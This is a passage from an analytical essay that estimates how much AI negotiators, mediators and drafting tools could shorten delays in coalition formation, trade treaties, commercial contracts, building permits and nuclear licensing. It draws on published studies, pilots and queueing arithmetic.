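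Groups can also agree too quickly. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, studied groups whose gains might grow if they waited. In theory, majority rule can lead such groups to settle too early, while unanimity never does, and the laboratory results supported this.

### Negotiators who answer to people at home

A minister who negotiates a treaty usually needs parliament's approval, and a party leader who negotiates a coalition needs the party's. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) calls this a two-level game because the negotiator bargains abroad and at home at the same time. The "win-set" is the range of deals that people at home would ratify.

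Suppose one country's parliament would accept a tariff cut of 10% to 30% and another's would accept 25% to 50%. The two ministers can agree only on a cut between 25% and 30%. If the first parliament would go no higher than 26%, its minister would have a stronger position, since the other side would have to accept a cut of 25% to 26% or get nothing. Ministers therefore tend to exaggerate opposition at home, and their counterparts tend to disbelieve them even when the opposition is real.

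An AI that persuades only the negotiators may produce a deal that their parliaments reject. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that failed for lack of support at home. An AI could perhaps avoid some such failures by studying legislators' speeches and votes and estimating which terms would pass. The other side could make the same estimate, so negotiators would also find it harder to bluff about what their parliaments would accept.

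### How long governments take to form

Coalition governments provide unusually good records of multi-party bargaining because elections and inaugurations have exact dates. *Pre-electoral coalitions, familiarity, and delays in government formation* (Bäck, Hellström and colleagues, 2024) reports that forming a government in Western Europe took about a month on average from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, and about two months from the late 1990s to the late 2010s. The average since the Second World War is about three months in Belgium and the Netherlands, while Greece, France and the United Kingdom normally need less than a week.

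*The Duration of Caretaker Periods and the Formation of Parliamentary Governments* (Bromo, 2026) measures the time between one government that has parliament's support and the next. Across 917 such periods in 34 countries from 1945 to 2020, the average was 60 days. It was 91 days when there was an election and 14 when there wasn't. Periods that began with the dissolution of parliament averaged 98 days, compared with 54 for those that began on election day. Most of that difference is probably the election campaign, so part of the 91 days is not bargaining time.

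*The Duration of Cabinet Formation Processes in Western Multi-Party Democracies* (Diermeier and van Roozendaal, 1998) found that the lengths of 304 formations fit a theory in which parties lack information about one another. *Bargaining Delays in the Government Formation Process* (Golder, 2010) found that uncertainty about which governments would be acceptable always causes delay, while the number of parties and the ideological distance between them cause delay only when there is enough uncertainty. If that is right, an AI that accurately predicted what each party would accept could save time even in a very divided parliament.

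Ecker and Meyer (2017), in *Coalition Bargaining Duration in Multiparty Democracies*, examined 303 attempts to form a coalition. They expected talks to be shorter when the parties have similar views, care about different issues, have just governed together or have experienced leaders, and found that such characteristics matter. Parties that care about different issues can trade, for example by giving one its farm policy and the other its schools policy. A skilled negotiator could find more of these trades, but couldn't make the leaders more experienced.

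Formal rules also affect how long it takes to form a government. In Bromo's analysis, caretaker periods lasted about 47% longer in countries where a new government has to win a vote in parliament after its appointment than in countries with no such vote. Parties may negotiate more carefully beforehand because they have to win that vote.

The longest cases are hard to explain with general causes. After the election of June 2010, Belgium took 541 days to form a government. Dutch-speaking and French-speaking parties disagreed about the powers of the regions and the boundaries of a voting district around Brussels. They settled a final dispute over the budget in November 2011, the day after a rating agency downgraded the country's debt. The downgrade made further delay more expensive, which may have led the parties to agree after argument had failed.

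The Dutch coalition talks of 2021–22 took 299 days and returned the same four parties to government. These parties already knew each other well, so familiarity evidently doesn't guarantee speed. Bäck and colleagues estimate that the most familiar parties reach agreement only about two weeks faster than complete strangers, and this result depends on how one measures familiarity.

Belgium took 239 days to form a government after its June 2024 election, while Germany took 72 after its February 2025 election. In Germany, the Christian Democrats had ruled out governing with the far-right AfD, so they could form a two-party majority only with the Social Democrats. This meant that the terms of the coalition were mainly uncertain, rather than its members.

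### Sweden's 134 days

Sweden took 134 days to form a government after its September 2018 election. The previous record was 40 days. Bäck and colleagues' statistical model predicted 48 days, so they interviewed 37 people, most of them directly involved, to find out what happened.

The Centre Party and the Liberals belonged to a four-party centre-right alliance that could govern only with the support of the Sweden Democrats, a radical-right party. Both had promised voters not to depend on the Sweden Democrats. They had to either break that promise or break up the alliance, and members of both parties disagreed about which to do. They began negotiating with the Social Democrats and the Greens only on 4 December, 86 days after the election.

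The four parties drafted an agreement in five days, but the Centre Party's board and members of parliament rejected it. This surprised the Social Democrats, who had taken the Centre leader's warnings for a bluff. In January, after about five more days of talks, all four parties accepted an agreement.

These four parties therefore spent only about ten of the 134 days negotiating together. An AI that made their talks instantaneous would have saved at most ten days, but one that produced an acceptable agreement in December would have saved about 40.

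Bäck and colleagues obtained the rejected draft and found that its policies differed little from those in the January agreement, which mainly added dates for the reforms. The Centre Party and the Liberals were going to support the government without joining it, so they worried that the Social Democrats would take office and then postpone the reforms. The Centre leader had complained publicly that the first draft was vague and lacked timetables. An AI could easily have found the undated promises and suggested dates. But officials from the two main parties had also settled some disputes before Christmas, so the timetable may not explain the whole change.

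Shortening the first 86 days would have required a different kind of persuasion. Even after three months, about a third of the Liberals' board members and members of parliament voted against working with the Social Democrats. An AI could have talked to all of them in one evening, but they were deciding whether to break a promise to voters and might have wanted time to hear from their supporters.

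### Trade agreements

Talks on 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 lasted 28 months on average, according to *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012), which took the start and end dates from news reports. The sample includes only talks that succeeded, so it leaves out those that dragged on and failed.

Doubling the number of countries reduced the rate at which talks concluded by about 36%. If that rate were constant over time, talks that would have taken 28 months would take about 44. Including countries from different regions halved the rate. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner, but how much the countries already sold to each other made no measurable difference.

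Moser and Rose also list the worldwide rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

| Round | Started | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | 1950 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973 | 102 | 74 |
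| Uruguay | 1986 | 123 | 91 |

The next round, which began in Doha in 2001 with more than 140 members, never produced a full agreement. But the number of participants isn't the only cause of delay. The Dillon round had just three more participants than the first Geneva round and took almost four times as long. The later rounds also covered harder subjects, such as subsidies, services and patents.

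The WTO normally decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2002, according to Miettinen and Vanberg, one member's refusal made the WTO miss its deadline for an agreement on patents and access to medicines. An AI that persuaded only the other members would not have prevented the delay.

Some agreements are much faster. The European Union and the United Kingdom negotiated a trade agreement in less than ten months in 2020. The tariffs between them were already zero, and their existing arrangements expired on 31 December. The 27 EU governments had also given one team a common mandate, so the British dealt with one counterpart instead of 27. The governments had to bargain among themselves over the mandate first, but having a single team kept them from reopening every point separately.

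### From an agreed text to a treaty in force

Moser and Rose note that governments often sign an agreement several weeks or months after announcing it, partly because lawyers need time to turn a political understanding into a contract. AI could probably reduce that time to days, since most of the work is drafting, checking and translation.

Ratification can take far longer. The EU and Canada began trade talks in 2009, finished them in 2014 and signed the agreement in October 2016, after the Belgian region of Wallonia delayed it. In 2025, some national parliaments still had not ratified it. The two sides avoided most of the wait by provisionally applying most of the agreement from September 2017.

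A treaty's ratification requirements can affect how soon it takes effect more than the number of governments that support it. The Paris climate agreement took effect in November 2016, less than 11 months after governments adopted it. It needed only 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and some governments, including the American one, could join without a new vote in the legislature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, must be ratified by all of 44 named countries. More than 170 countries have ratified it, but it is still not in force 30 years later because several of the 44 have not.

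A persuader could concentrate on the missing countries, but they have the strongest reasons to refuse. North Korea wants to keep testing nuclear weapons or at least be paid for stopping, and a better argument about radioactive fallout would probably not change that.

### AI as a player and as a mediator

AI has already negotiated successfully in a game with many parties. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players make private deals and then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their word. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a system for planning moves, played 40 online games against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, though its success came partly from planning good moves. The game limited the time for talks each turn, so the results can't show whether Cicero reached agreements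 any sooner.

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, helps groups find a statement they can all support. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and selects one with broad appeal. It then revises that statement in response to the members' criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so the AI's advantage over an experienced diplomat could be smaller or absent.

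Human mediators have long used a similar method. At Camp David in September 1978, American mediators showed Egypt and Israel a single draft, asked for criticisms and rewrote it, about 23 times in 13 days. An AI could write 23 drafts in a few minutes, but the leaders would still have to read each one and consult their advisers. If an AI predicted their objections well enough to need only five drafts, and each took half a day to discuss, the drafting might take two and a half days. After the summit, Egypt and Israel needed another six months to turn the Camp David framework into a peace treaty.

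A government that endorses a treaty may have to close coal mines or admit foreign competitors, while participants in the Habermas experiments didn't have to do anything after they endorsed a statement. The government also can't be sure that the others will comply. The Swedish parties had nearly the same policies on paper in December as in January, but the Centre Party wanted more assurance that the government would carry them out.

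A mediator that all the parties trusted could ask each one privately for its limits and look for a deal that fits them all. The parties would tell it more than they would tell each other, but each could still gain by overstating its needs, as a house seller can by overstating the lowest price they would accept. The mediator could do more to ease the fear that others will break their promises, by proposing terms in which each step depends on the one before. For example, one country might cut its tariffs by a tenth each year as long as the other does the same.

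It could also propose that a treaty take effect once 20 of the 27 governments have ratified it, binding only those that have. If each government needs four weeks on average, the 20th ratifies after about five weeks, compared with 15.6 weeks for all 27. This works for a treaty on sharing weather data, which is useful with 20 members, but less well for a minimum corporate tax, because companies could move their profits to the seven countries that stayed out.

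## Automated negotiation in real commerce

Commercial contracts are easier to automate than treaties because a contract usually needs only two signatures and a large company may sign thousands a year. Several companies already let software negotiate with their suppliers.

### How long ordinary contracts take

The best baseline comes from World Commerce & Contracting (WorldCC), a non-profit association for people who manage contracts. Its *CCM benchmark manufacturing and processing* (2024) gives average times from bid to agreement for domestic contracts across all industries. WorldCC's *Benchmark report 2023* (2023), based on data from 756 organisations, estimates how common each type of contract is and how much money it covers.

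| Complexity | Average time | Share of contracts | Share of spending and revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 weeks | 72% | 30% |
| Medium | 12 weeks | 16% | 32% |
| High | 23 weeks | 12% | 38% |

Together, these figures imply that the average contract takes about 8 weeks, or about 14 weeks if contracts are weighted by value. The last column is rough, because over 70% of organisations don't know how their money divides between types of contract. The *2025 Contracting Benchmark Report* (2025) from Ironclad, which sells contract software, gives an average of 42 days from creating a contract to signing it. Ironclad probably starts counting later than WorldCC does.

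The manufacturers WorldCC surveyed blamed the delay equally on the other party and on their own internal review and approval. A company could therefore save a lot of time by speeding up its internal process, without persuading anyone outside the company.

### Walmart's pilot

Walmart, an early user of AI negotiators, tested a chatbot from Pactum in Canada for three months. The chatbot negotiated with suppliers of things Walmart uses rather than sells, such as shopping carts and fleet services. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023), which summarises a 2022 Harvard Business Review article, reports that Walmart invited about 100 small suppliers and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64%, against a target of 20%. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its time to pay to an average of 35 days.

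Accounts differ on what the 64% is a percentage of. Talking Logistics applies it to the 100 suppliers Walmart invited, which would mean 64 deals. *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from the supply-chain trade association ASCM, applies it to the suppliers that took part, which would mean about 57.

The average negotiation took 11 days because the suppliers replied at their own pace, even though the chatbot could answer immediately. According to ASCM, the suppliers liked not feeling rushed. A human buyer as slow as the suppliers would have doubled the total to 22 days. If a typical deal needed four replies from the supplier, a first offer good enough to accept at once would have cut the 11 days to about three.

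Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported in 2023 that Walmart's chatbot closed deals in days rather than weeks. *Negotiating with a robot*, from the Dutch research institute CWI, says days rather than weeks or months. Neither describes a comparison group. Many of the suppliers in Walmart's pilot had standard contracts that Walmart would not otherwise have negotiated, because the savings didn't justify a buyer's time. With these suppliers, the chatbot got Walmart better terms but added a negotiation where there had been none.

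Running many negotiations at once probably saves much more time than answering quickly. By 2023 Walmart's chatbot had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously. If five human buyers did the same work at two hours per negotiation, they would need 20 weeks, and the average supplier would wait about ten weeks for its turn. Software that starts every negotiation on the first day removes this wait, even if it is no better than a human buyer, as long as it gets acceptable terms.

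Suppliers don't seem to have minded dealing with software. Fox Business reports that about 75% preferred the chatbot to a human, although suppliers who disliked the idea may have declined to take part. In bargaining experiments, however, people made worse offers to players labelled as AI.

### Which deals companies let AI close

Companies give AI negotiators very different amounts of authority. Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart lets AI settle restocking terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices uses a tool that can mark up non-disclosure agreements on its own. The shipping company Maersk uses AI to negotiate freight services, but a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used AI to negotiate maintenance and operations contracts,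 but people still made the critical decisions.

PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported in July that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI to make binding deals on a large scale. Companies were still working out how much authority to give the software.

In November 2026 Amazon made it easier for companies to delegate software purchases to AI agents. According to *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026), customers of Amazon's online software store can give an agent a budget and decide which purchases need a person's approval. An agent building a website could choose a sign-in service, pay for a month and test it without asking anyone.

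Permission to spend money doesn't remove every delay. In a June 2026 survey that Shao cites, 39% of business software buyers named IT security reviews as the biggest source of delay after choosing a vendor. One review can cover 50 to 60 requirements. The head of Drata, which sells software for these reviews, says an AI agent reduces weeks of emails and questionnaires to minutes. The agent searches the vendor's documents for evidence on each requirement and quotes the relevant passage so a reviewer can check it. This saves time by finding evidence faster, without persuading reviewers to accept less of it.

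### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested trading in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. For a week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their personal belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents advertised items, haggled and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the employees, who met afterwards to exchange the goods.

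The interviews took at most 11.5 hours in total, or less than four minutes of human time per deal. Employees would probably have spent much longer writing advertisements and haggling. But the short interviews left gaps in the agents' instructions, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one they already had.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals did not count. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

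The employees with Haiku didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average fairness rating was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or, after accounting for asking prices, on what people earned.

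The participants were volunteers at an AI company who traded cheap goods with colleagues, and Anthropic doesn't recommend using agents this way in the real world. Still, the results suggest that a company can't rely on its managers to sense when their agent is getting poor terms. It would need to compare prices across many deals, which it could do afterwards without delaying any of them.

### Deciding before the negotiation starts

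When an AI can close a deal alone, people decide beforehand what it may agree to. Pactum's *Capture savings* tells customers that they set the rules and limits before launch, and that anything outside those limits goes to their own staff. Pactum offers to start a pilot of around 150 negotiations within two to four weeks. Three weeks of preparation is a small delay if it covers 150 contracts, but a large one for a single contract that would normally take five weeks.

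How much an AI is authorized to agree to can matter more than its speed. Suppose an AI closes deals within its limits in two days, and the rest take 20 days because a manager has to approve them. If 10% of deals go to the manager, the average is 3.8 days. If 40% do, it is 9.2 days. Making the AI's own deals instantaneous would cut the average by less than two days in either case.

Pactum claims that one of its customers, the utility company SUEZ, cut the time to process purchase requests by 90% and eliminated 80% of manual reviews. Pactum chose this example to sell its software, but if the figures are right, much of the time saved probably came from needing fewer approvals.

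If both sides send AI agents with mandates, the agents can quickly discover whether a deal is possible. A buyer's agent authorized to pay up to $105,000 and a seller's agent authorized to accept as little as $98,000 could settle in seconds. If the seller's minimum is $108,000, the agents will fail to agree just as quickly, and their owners will have to decide whether to change the limits. Each owner has a reason to wait for the other to concede first. The strategic delay that bargaining theory predicts could therefore reappear between rounds of automated negotiation, while the owners reconsider their mandates.

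Agreeing terms in advance saves time in clinical trial contracts, even without AI. *A collaborative, academic approach to optimizing the national clinical research infrastructure* cites data in which negotiating the terms took 55 days on average, not counting the budget and ethical approval. With a master agreement, which settles the general terms for many trials at once, the time could fall to 22 days. A group of 25 American research centres helped develop a standard contract, which took two years to agree on. More than 300 organisations have since accepted its terms.

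A superhuman negotiator might be especially useful for negotiating standard contracts, because it would have to persuade each organisation's lawyers only once. If it helped the research centres agree on a standard contract in six months instead of two years, every later trial could benefit sooner.

Standard terms are less useful when people keep reopening them. More than 90% of transactions in WorldCC's survey started from standard templates, but these were still negotiated more than 60% of the time. One remedy is to approve fallback terms in advance, so that staff know what they can concede without asking a lawyer. The share of organisations whose templates include such fallbacks rose from 32% in 2021 to 46% in 2023.

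### Large and unusual contracts

Companies tend to extend an AI's authority gradually. Vladimir Keil, who runs the purchasing-software company Lio, described this process in an October 2026 interview, reported in Chinese by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. Customers start with deals of $10,000 or $20,000, and a person approves every step the AI proposes. As they come to trust it, they let it negotiate alone on purchases worth up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Human experts stay involved in contracts worth hundreds of millions, and the AI gives them facts during the talks.

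Keil says that large companies used to ignore purchases under $50,000, so even an imperfect AI negotiator was better than none. That argument doesn't apply to large contracts, which people already negotiate carefully. Even according to an interview promoting Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026), major contracts still need human judgment.

The cost of mistakes helps explain which deals companies let an AI close without human review. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 1% of deals, and each mistake costs 20% of the contract's value. The expected loss is 0.2% of the contract's value, which is $40 on a $20,000 order and $400,000 on a $200 million contract. If a manager's review costs $500 and catches every mistake, it is worthwhile only for contracts above $250,000. If the AI made serious mistakes in only 0.1% of deals, that threshold would rise to $2.5 million.

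An executive at the compliance company Vanta told Shao that deals of seven to nine figures will always have a "human in the loop". That may not hold for routine deals of a few million dollars if AI becomes reliable enough.

Unusual contracts are harder to delegate, whatever their value, because people often can't say what they would accept until they see the other side's proposal, and they can't spread the work of writing a mandate over many similar deals. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* reports that agreements with the hospitals in its trial of a device for children took nearly ten months, compared with an earlier average of 103 days for clinical trial agreements. In *Regulatory delays in a multinational clinical stroke trial*, which covered more than 80 sites in nine European countries, the agreement with each site took a median of 194 days, the slowest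 single step in a process that took a median of 784 days.

By WorldCC's figures, if AI made every low-complexity contract instantaneous and didn't speed up the others, the average contract time would fall by 43%, from 8.3 weeks to 4.7. Weighted by money, the average would fall by only 11%, from 14.1 weeks to 12.6. Faster orders for office supplies wouldn't help a new factory open sooner if it had to wait 23 weeks for the contract for its main machinery to be signed.

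## Permits and licences: delay on the applicant's side and the reviewer's

The factory's owner would also have to wait for permits. Applicants hold the file themselves for much of such waits, though they often blame the permit office. The City of Fairfax's *Permit Review Metrics* (2025) divides the wait in Fairfax, Virginia, into applicant time, when the applicant has the file, and reviewer time, when the permit office has it. Permits to alter a home took 2.25 weeks on average, with 1.25 weeks of applicant time and 0.99 weeks of reviewer time. Applicants submitted their plans an average of 1.63 times, so many of them needed more than one review round, a cycle of submission, official comments and resubmission.

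If an AI did all of the applicant's work instantly, only the 0.99 weeks of reviewer time would remain, and the process would be 2.3 times as fast. If the AI's first submission also drew no comments from staff, only the first review would remain, which takes 0.47 weeks on average, and the process would be 4.8 times as fast. Neither speedup requires staff to work faster or anyone to persuade them.

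The second figure is an upper limit, because resubmissions account for only about 0.7 of the 1.25 weeks of applicant time. Applicants may spend the rest on tasks such as paying the fee, which the AI would also have to do immediately to reach that figure.

### Who holds the file

Larger projects in Fairfax would gain about as much if applicants responded instantly, and more if the first submission were perfect, because they go through more rounds of review.

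| Application | Total time | Share with applicant | Submissions | Speed-up from an instant applicant | Speed-up from a perfect first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home alteration | 2.25 weeks | 56% | 1.63 | 2.3 times | 4.8 times |
| Home addition | 8.65 weeks | 50% | 2.24 | 2.0 times | 8.2 times |
| Commercial alteration | 6.81 weeks | 54% | 2.29 | 2.2 times | 6.0 times |
| Fitting out a shop or office | 11.6 weeks | 59% | 2.5 | 2.5 times | 7.5 times |
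| Major site plan | 10.57 months | 53% | 3.25 | 2.1 times | 6.2 times |

Some of these averages cover few cases, and the one for major site plans covers only eight. A perfect first submission is also harder for a large site than for a new bathroom.

Reviewer time can be misleading too, because some of it is spent waiting. Permits for new houses in Fairfax took 59 weeks, and staff held the file for 51 of them. But the building permit often sits with staff until several departments approve a separate plan for grading the land. The City of Medicine Hat's *Application Review Times* (2026) also counts the days before anyone opens an application as staff time. Average totals in that Canadian city ranged from 2.2 to 10.7 business days in early 2026, depending on the month and the type of application.

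Many places don't record whether a permit application is with the applicant or the reviewer. ECOnorthwest's *Residential Development Permitting Analysis* covers about 17,000 building permits that Oregon cities and counties issued from 2020 to 2025. The median wait for homes with one or two units was 72 days in the state's computer system and 85 days in local systems. For buildings with more units, it was 302 and 288 days. Permits for one- and two-unit homes often seemed to take longer than state law allows, but the legal limit applies only to reviewer time, which the researchers couldn't reliably separate from applicant time. A city that wanted to use AI to speed up permits would need to measure the two separately to know whether to help applicants or reviewers.

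Better records exist for medical devices. The riskiest devices need premarket approval from the FDA, and the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) counts the agency's days and the company's days separately. For applications from fiscal year 2024 that didn't go to an outside panel, decisions took 320 days on average, 171 with the FDA and 149 with the company. If companies had responded instantly, the process would have been 1.9 times as fast. Averages for later years are lower only because many of the slow applications are still open.

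Nearly all the variation in time came from the companies. The FDA aims to decide within 180 days of its own review time, and it took between 175 and 180 days for the middle 60% of applications. The companies took between 13 and 340 days for the middle 60%. The agency seems to use nearly all the time it has, much as negotiators do before a deadline. A more convincing application might therefore save little of the FDA's time unless it avoided a round of questions.

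Devices similar to ones already on the market go through a quicker procedure called 510(k) clearance. In the FDA's cardiovascular office, 510(k) decisions for 2024 averaged 74 days with the agency and 79 with the company, over 1.77 review cycles. Two other offices had similar splits. By September 2025, the FDA had met 14 of its review goals for 2024 submissions but missed the goal it shares with industry for total 510(k) time.

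Companies have been able to draft submissions with AI for several years, but the overall wait has not clearly fallen. MedTech Dive (2026) cites analysts who put the average 510(k) clearance time at about 156 days in the first half of 2026, up about a week.

### Applications drafted by AI

The US Department of Energy (2026) reported in March that an AI tool called Gordian had turned safety documents for a generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page section of a licence application, in the form required by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Gordian took one day to do work that typically takes a team of people four to six weeks.

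The result was only one chapter, and it was not ready to submit. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that an expert reviewer considered it typical of a "Revision 0", or first draft. Gordian had trouble distinguishing a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating ranges, and an engineer would have to correct such mistakes before submission. Gordian also listed information missing from the source documents. The list could save more time than the fast writing, since an omission that the company finds in a day might otherwise lead to another review round.

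An earlier test produced a weaker draft. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write a chapter about a small reactor. Nuclear safety analysts estimated that the draft would halve the work, but nobody timed it. The draft gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the test facility can take only 20. It also described an emergency cooling system that the design doesn't have, and included the AI's comments on its own writing. Current models would probably avoid most of these errors.

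Even if the draft were perfect, a saving of four to six weeks would be small compared with the time the regulator takes. NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* lists recent safety reviews that took between 10 and 22 months. The review of TerraPower's application to build a reactor in Wyoming took 18 months. If a company spent six weeks writing before a review of that length, drafting in one day would cut the total by about 7%.

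The saving could be larger if the writing takes longer. Suppose an application has 12 chapters of this length and one team writes them in turn, taking six weeks over each. The writing then takes 72 weeks, and an AI that wrote a chapter a day would nearly halve the total time. In practice, companies can have several teams write at once, and much of the text can't be written until engineers finish the design or tests it describes.

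The NRC has saved more time in other ways. It had planned 27 months for the TerraPower review and finished nine months early. It reviewed Kairos Power's first Hermes test reactor in 18 months. The second took 10, partly because the NRC reused environmental information from the first. Reviewers who already knew the design may also have worked faster. The NRC doesn't attribute any of these savings to AI.

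### AI on the reviewer's side

The NRC has started using AI itself. It is testing one tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant, and its staff use Microsoft's Copilot to find precedents and compare documents. It has given no figures for the time saved. The Department of Energy cites a study's estimate that AI could cut review cycles by as much as 50%.

So far there seem to be no published measurements of how much sooner any city has issued permits because of AI. Seattle DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026) reports that an AI permit checker was 87% accurate at finding missing items and 92% accurate at judging whether a design met the rules, but these figures don't measure time. Everett, near Seattle, is expanding a trial meant to reduce delays, according to Seattle DJC's *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits* (2026). Eichler's *AI tools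 aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (2026) describes two tools that the British government announced in June to process English planning applications faster.

High accuracy may save fewer rounds than expected. If the 87% means that the checker finds each missing item with 87% probability, it would find all five items missing from a set of plans only about half the time. In the other half, the applicant would fix everything on the list and still get the plans back. Raising the probability to 98% would avoid the extra round in about 90% of cases.

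### Where the 65% comes from

The claim that AI could make nuclear licensing 65% shorter is a calculated estimate. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the applicant's AI and the regulator's AI exchange questions and answers directly, while people approve every binding step. The paper estimates that this would reduce a conventional 42-month process to 15 months. If each side used AI but people still passed messages between them, the process would take an estimated 21 months.

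The model is based on the company NuScale's first reactor design, about which the NRC asked about 4,000 formal questions. The answers that take longest to complete determine the length of the review, and in the model these are the answers to the 7% of questions about new methods or standards. Some of those questions depend on earlier answers, in chains of up to six. Each answer needs 15 days of physics simulation, a week of human checking and five days to pass between the applicant and the NRC. The 15 months divide up as follows.

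| Part of the projected process | Days |
|---|---|
| Fixed period before the application | 180 |
| People checking what the AI has drafted | 126 |
| Physics simulations | 105 |
| Passing questions and answers between the two sides | 35 |
| Total | 446 |

AI drafting takes at most six hours per answer and runs at the same time as the simulations, so faster drafting would save no more time. Doubling the speed of the people who check the drafts would save nine weeks. The difference between 15 months and 21 months comes entirely from assuming that an exchange about these questions takes five days between AIs and 30 days between people.

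The size of the saving also depends on the comparison. NRC reviews have become much shorter than 42 months. The review of NuScale's second, similar design took 22 months, or 28 with the same six months added for preparation, and 15 months would be 46% less than 28. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) lists 15 months beside seven years for NuScale, which would make the reduction 82%. It labels the 15 months a "current result", but nobody has yet licensed a reactor this way.

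Dave and colleagues tested the system on an invented application for fault-detection software. The regulator's AI asked about the software's error rates and accepted the answers after two rounds of questions, in less than two minutes. The NRC normally needs 60 to 90 days for a formal question and answer. In a second case, the regulator's AI asked for test results, and the applicant's AI answered that the test reports were unfinished and nobody independent had checked them. The regulator's AI then drafted a formal request for the reports. Faster conversation helped in the first case because the information already existed.

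It is unclear how many real questions resemble the first case. Dave and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,236 documents from reactor reviews and found that 95% recorded no outside obstacle, such as waiting for a supplier's data. They infer that a quick exchange could settle many questions. But in their own model, only 12% of questions are routine and 57% are complex, and each complex question takes an average of 120 hours of work.

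### More rounds, more applications and more objections

Speeding up one side can change how the other behaves. Honolulu's permit office added staff and training, and cut its average time for checking a set of house plans from a peak of six months or more to nine days. Yet Jedra (2025), in *Speedier Reviews, Quicker Honolulu Building Permits?*, found that residential permits issued in 2024 had taken a median of 288 days, the longest on record.

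One reason may be that plans went back and forth more often. Applicants who had waited at least two years averaged four or five rounds for most of 2024, and six by January 2025. The office's director thought architects often returned plans without fixing the problems, so they could tell clients the city had the file. Architects complained that inexperienced reviewers made comments that didn't make sense. One homeowner who had waited more than 400 days found that her architect had held the plans for 208 business days.

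The record wait is for permits issued in 2024, so it might also be high because the office cleared many old applications that year. Delays had also moved to other steps, such as stormwater drainage review. Honolulu's experience shows that a much faster review can coincide with a longer wait, but it doesn't prove that quick comments cause more rounds. The city planned to replace the first two rounds with an AI checker from summer 2025, which would help most if architects fixed everything the checker found.

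AI may also increase the number of applications. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, partly because AI had made mass applications easy. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Mass applications are less likely for building permits, because an applicant usually needs a site and has to pay a fee, but a developer could still submit several versions of a project to see which the city prefers.

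A small increase in submissions can cause a long delay at a busy office. In the simplest queueing model, submissions arrive at random and some take longer to review than others. If an office can review c submissions per week and receives a, each submission spends an average of 1/(c − a) weeks there. The table starts with an office that can review ten a week and receives nine.

| Change | Submissions received per week | Submissions the office can review per week | Average time at the office |
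|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 | 1 week |
| Slightly more submissions | 9.5 | 10 | 2 weeks |
| Slightly longer submissions | 9 | 9.5 | 2 weeks |
| More and longer submissions | 9.5 | 9.5 | Grows without limit |
| The same, but reviewers work 20% faster | 9.5 | 11.4 | 0.5 weeks |
| Applicants need 1 submission instead of 1.63 | 5.5 | 10 | 0.2 weeks |

The last row shows why the quality of applications matters so much. A single applicant with an excellent AI avoids only its own extra rounds, but if every applicant had one, the office would have far fewer files to read and could answer each much sooner. The benefit would disappear if people also used it to submit many more applications.

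Opponents of a project can use AI too. In 2025, a service called Objector launched in Britain. It scans planning applications for grounds to object and writes the objection letters. A planning lawyer reported seeing AI-written objections that cited nonexistent appeal decisions. Officers have to look up each cited decision before they can dismiss it. If 30 neighbours each sent a letter with four different claims, and each claim took ten minutes to check, the officer would need 20 hours to check them all.

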